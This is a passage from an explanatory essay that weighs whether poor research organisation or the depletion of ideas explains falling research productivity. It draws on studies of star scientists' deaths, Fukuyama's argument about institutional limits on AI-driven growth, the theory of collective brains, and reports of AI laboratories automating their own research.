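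To see what happened to these scientists' fields, the study took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and used a medical database to find the papers closest to it in subject. It treated each set of related papers as a small subfield. For instance, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz died in 2003, and a 1998 paper from his laboratory on how yeast forms spores has 72 closely related papers. The study compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 built in the same way around papers from the same journals and years whose senior authors were still alive. Publication in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths.

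After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the subfield as a whole grew by about 5%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. The extra papers by other scientists were unusually good, at least as measured by citations:

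| Citation rank among papers published that year | Change in papers by scientists who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Only the increases above the 75th percentile are statistically distinguishable from zero.

Newcomers to the subfield wrote most of these papers, and the star's old competitors wrote few of them. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it did not increase. According to the disruption index, the newcomers did not overturn what the field already believed.

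Hardly any of the stars were in a position to block outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stay away because they don't want to challenge a famous scientist. In line with this, outsiders' papers rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations but by only about 4% after the death of a less-cited one. The star's former co-authors may still keep outsiders away afterwards. The rise was smaller where they held influential positions or received much of the field's funding, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

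This is good evidence that social structure affects which ideas people pursue, but weaker evidence that it affects how much science achieves. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. If those would have been just as good, science as a whole gained nothing. The study also covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions from it. Established leaders can help a young field by getting everyone to build on the same methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

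### How much better organisation could recover

If a reform made every researcher in the country twice as productive, extending HHMI's effect on top papers to all research, growth would double at once. But with a β of 3.4, depletion would gradually cancel the boost to growth, leaving technology about 23% above the path it would otherwise have followed. Research productivity has been falling by about 5% a year, so the reform would make up for about 14 years of decline.

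If there were no depletion, the boost would last, but bad organisation would then have to explain the whole decline. Organisation has probably become worse in some ways, such as the crowding of attention onto famous papers in large fields and the allocation of research among firms. But the measured effects are far too small to account for an 8-fold fall since the 1960s. Neither study of life scientists shows whether organisation has become worse, because HHMI's rules may always have been better than the NIH's, and the study of deaths estimates a single average effect over almost thirty years.

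The diagnosis is therefore partly right. Better organisation could plausibly bring a large one-off gain, and a doubling would be very valuable. But the evidence does not show that poor organisation caused most of the decline.

### Good designs that nobody builds

The claim about limits concerns what happens after someone has a good idea. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues against forecasts that AI will raise economic growth to 10 or 20% a year. He recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that AI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries.

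Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but Fukuyama lists reasons many cities don't have one. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, and unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation. Business owners don't want their streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who threatens the trade. Fukuyama says a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

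He also argues more generally that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds back growth. People collectively have more cognitive ability than ever before, but they still have to make physical objects. Designers have to build prototypes of these objects, watch them fail and try again, and he thinks no amount of intelligence can replace that process.

The water example is persuasive about why some countries are poor, but it is less relevant to research productivity in rich countries, most of which built their water systems long ago and now depend on new ideas for growth. Humanity's growing cognitive ability doesn't show that institutions are the real constraint either, because the depletion of ideas would also explain why more researchers haven't produced faster growth.

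The Economic Innovation Group applies a similar argument to the United States. It starts with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects powerful AI to resemble a country of geniuses. The United States has already tried something like this on a smaller scale. The share of inventors in its workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth remained weak. Fort and colleagues found that the growth firms get from their patents had held up, while other growth had disappeared. If so, millions of artificial geniuses could produce ideas that the economy fails to spread.

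The think tank points to several signs that the American economy has become less adaptable. Fewer firms grow very fast. A firm that invents something or faces a jump in demand now creates fewer jobs than it once would have, and the most productive firms are pulling further ahead of the rest. The underlying cause is uncertain. The essay cites research by Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok that finds federal regulation, a popular explanation, cannot explain the decline on its own.

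Poor diffusion would also reduce the benefit of new ideas but not eliminate it. In Fort and colleagues' data, patents predict about 2 percentage points of sales growth for patenting firms over five years. If AI raised that contribution tenfold, these firms' sales would grow by another 18 points, or about 3.4% a year, even if firms learned no more from one another than they do now. The gain to the economy would be smaller, because some of those sales would come from rivals, but it could still be large. The Economic Innovation Group itself accepts that AI may raise growth through new ideas and by making existing goods and services cheaper to provide.

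### Collective brains

In a stronger version of the argument, individual intelligence was never the main source of invention. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study how cultures evolve, describe human societies as collective brains. In their account, people mostly innovate by combining existing ideas, improving them slightly or making lucky mistakes, and copying whatever works. According to the review *Animal and human innovation*, Henrich and Muthukrishna reject the view that inventions come from unusually inventive individuals or require understanding why something works.

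*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, including Muthukrishna, 2022) describes what determines how fast a society innovates as a "collective brain". Larger and better-connected societies innovate faster because each person has more people to learn from. Societies also innovate faster when people pass on knowledge accurately, through language, teaching and writing, and when their members know different things, which gives them more ideas to combine.

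Each of these advantages has a drawback. Large groups are hard to coordinate, so they divide into departments and firms. People in very close contact tend to become alike, which leaves fewer new combinations. Specialists may know so little of each other's work that they cannot cooperate. The paper illustrates this problem with a model in which each person has a fixed capacity to learn. With a capacity of 12 and four subjects, someone can reach level 12 in one subject or level 3 in all four. A group of specialists knows more than a group of generalists, but its members have no subject in common. People can specialise further in a larger population. In New York, for example, a doctor can specialise in one part of the kidney system because other doctors cover the rest.

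This theory helps explain why some groups of equally able people invent more than others, but it is less useful for explaining why research productivity fell. There are far more researchers than in the 1960s, and they can reach one another instantly, so a simple version of the theory predicts faster progress. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues can point to the difficulty of coordination and the pressure to conform, or to how much there is to learn. They cite the observation that students without a doctorate rarely learn any mathematics developed after 1900. But if connection can either help or harm innovation, the theory will fit almost any record of progress unless someone measures the harm separately.

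Studies of collective brains also cannot show that social structure matters more than intelligence, because they compare groups of humans, who differ enormously in how they are organised but not very much in the brains they were born with. Social structure will therefore explain most of the differences between these groups, even if a large increase in intelligence would have a larger effect. The studies of grants and deaths show that social structure matters, but they have the same limitation because they were designed to hold talent constant.

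### Whether past leaps in intelligence were social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the social account to AI. All three belong to a Google research team, and James Evans also co-wrote the study of crowding in large scientific fields. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" created new kinds of groups and did not depend on upgrading individual brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though the scribes who kept them did not understand what the accounts did for the economy.

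They expect AI to follow this pattern, with billions of people and even more AI agents working together in changing combinations. Developers should therefore put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom can function with different people because everyone knows what judges, lawyers and juries are supposed to do, and agents could have similarly well-defined roles.

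Their newest evidence comes from AI models. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often resembled an argument among several people who question and correct one another, though developers had not trained the models to argue with themselves. When the researchers encouraged this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. In other experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational.

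If this is right, good reasoning has something in common with good discussion. But it weakens the idea that social structure limits what intelligence can achieve, because a single model trained only for accuracy developed a useful imitation of a social process. A few simulated voices are also very different from a scientific community, whose members have different knowledge and can run experiments to settle their arguments.

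The historical argument depends partly on what counts as intelligence. Language is a social tool, but it also requires a brain that can learn it. Brain size and group size rose together in primates, so we can't tell from this pattern which mattered more. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", and do not predict slow progress. They disagree with Good mainly about whether the explosion will come from one machine or from many minds working together.

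### Whether AI could learn institutions or avoid them

AI might help with social problems as well as technical ones, although the argument about limits assumes that it will remain helpless with them. AI models are trained on an enormous record of how people negotiate, legislate and run organisations. Fukuyama writes of the city without clean water, "What we don’t have is an implementation plan", and an intelligent adviser could help to write one. The plan might include retraining for workers, a digging schedule that avoids disrupting the busiest streets, and a way to finance the pipes without raising taxes.

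Other obstacles would remain. A plan to remove an armed gang is useless without a government willing and able to act on it. Most reforms also leave someone worse off, and that person may understand the plan perfectly and still oppose it. Suppose a city takes one year to design a water system and nine years to agree on it, pay for it and build it. A machine that designs it instantly saves one year out of ten. If the machine also helps people finish the other work in half the time, it saves five and a half. In this case, knowledge of social structure would save much more time than engineering skill, but the city would still wait four and a half years.

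AI agents might also avoid some of the faults of human research by forming a community. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each a different task and combine the results. In the terms of the collective-brain theory, such a community would be large and could pass on knowledge almost perfectly, but it might lack diversity, which Trammell warns is a problem with identical copies. Agents would have no careers to protect, so they might be quicker than a biologist to challenge a leading figure. But they learn from papers that people wrote, and could easily pick up people's deference to famous names.

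AI research can accelerate without either of these possibilities coming true, because the work takes place inside a few companies. An AI laboratory that finds a better algorithm can use it without persuading voters, unions or a finance minister. Fukuyama makes a similar distinction when he says that software spreads easily and physical products do not. His argument is therefore weakest for research on AI software and strongest for the wider economy that the software is supposed to transform.

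Companies are already trying to use AI this way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that Google scientist Jeff Dean was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate research, starting by improving its own AI systems. People in the industry still chose research goals, checked results and ran the computing infrastructure. Axios added that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and governments have to develop expertise. Much of the report comes from executives who are raising money for this technology, so it is better evidence of what they are attempting than of how close they are to succeeding.

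Even if narrow capabilities get far ahead of broad ones, the laboratories cannot ignore outside institutions indefinitely, because they need chips, electricity and planning permission for data centres, and customers to pay for all of it. These institutions might barely affect the next few improvements in software, but they could determine how long the improvements continue.

### Observations that would separate the views

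A funder could test the diagnosis by randomly assigning scientists to either long grants with few conditions or ordinary ones, with the same amount of money in each. The trial would have to run long enough to show a trend as well as an initial effect. If the group with long grants did better at first but its research productivity then fell at the usual rate, depletion would be the better explanation for the decline. If its productivity stopped falling while the other group's kept falling, organisation would explain much more of it.

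Intelligence and organisation are easier to compare in AI agents than in people, because researchers can vary both. They could give an older and a newer model the same research problems and the same computing budget, and test each first as a single agent and then as a well-organised team. If the older model in a team beat the newer one on its own, organisation would have mattered more than a generation of progress in the models. They would need to try several kinds of team, since a bad one could make organisation look useless. They would also need to use problems with no known answer, because the argument is about progress on such problems.

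An experiment could also test whether social structure limits what intelligence can achieve. A development bank could offer many cities the same AI system to help plan and negotiate water projects, choose at random which cities receive it first, and count the households that get piped water. If the cities with AI connected more households under the same laws and politicians, that would suggest that a lack of knowledge had been part of the problem. If they produced better plans but laid no more pipes, Fukuyama would be right about those cities.

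If software inside AI laboratories improved faster and faster while national productivity hardly changed, institutions would be limiting the use of AI but not its development. If progress inside the laboratories also stalled while computers and money were still plentiful, that would point to depletion or to the way the laboratories organise their research. A stall caused by delays to power stations or a lack of paying customers would show that the wider institutions limit AI research as well.
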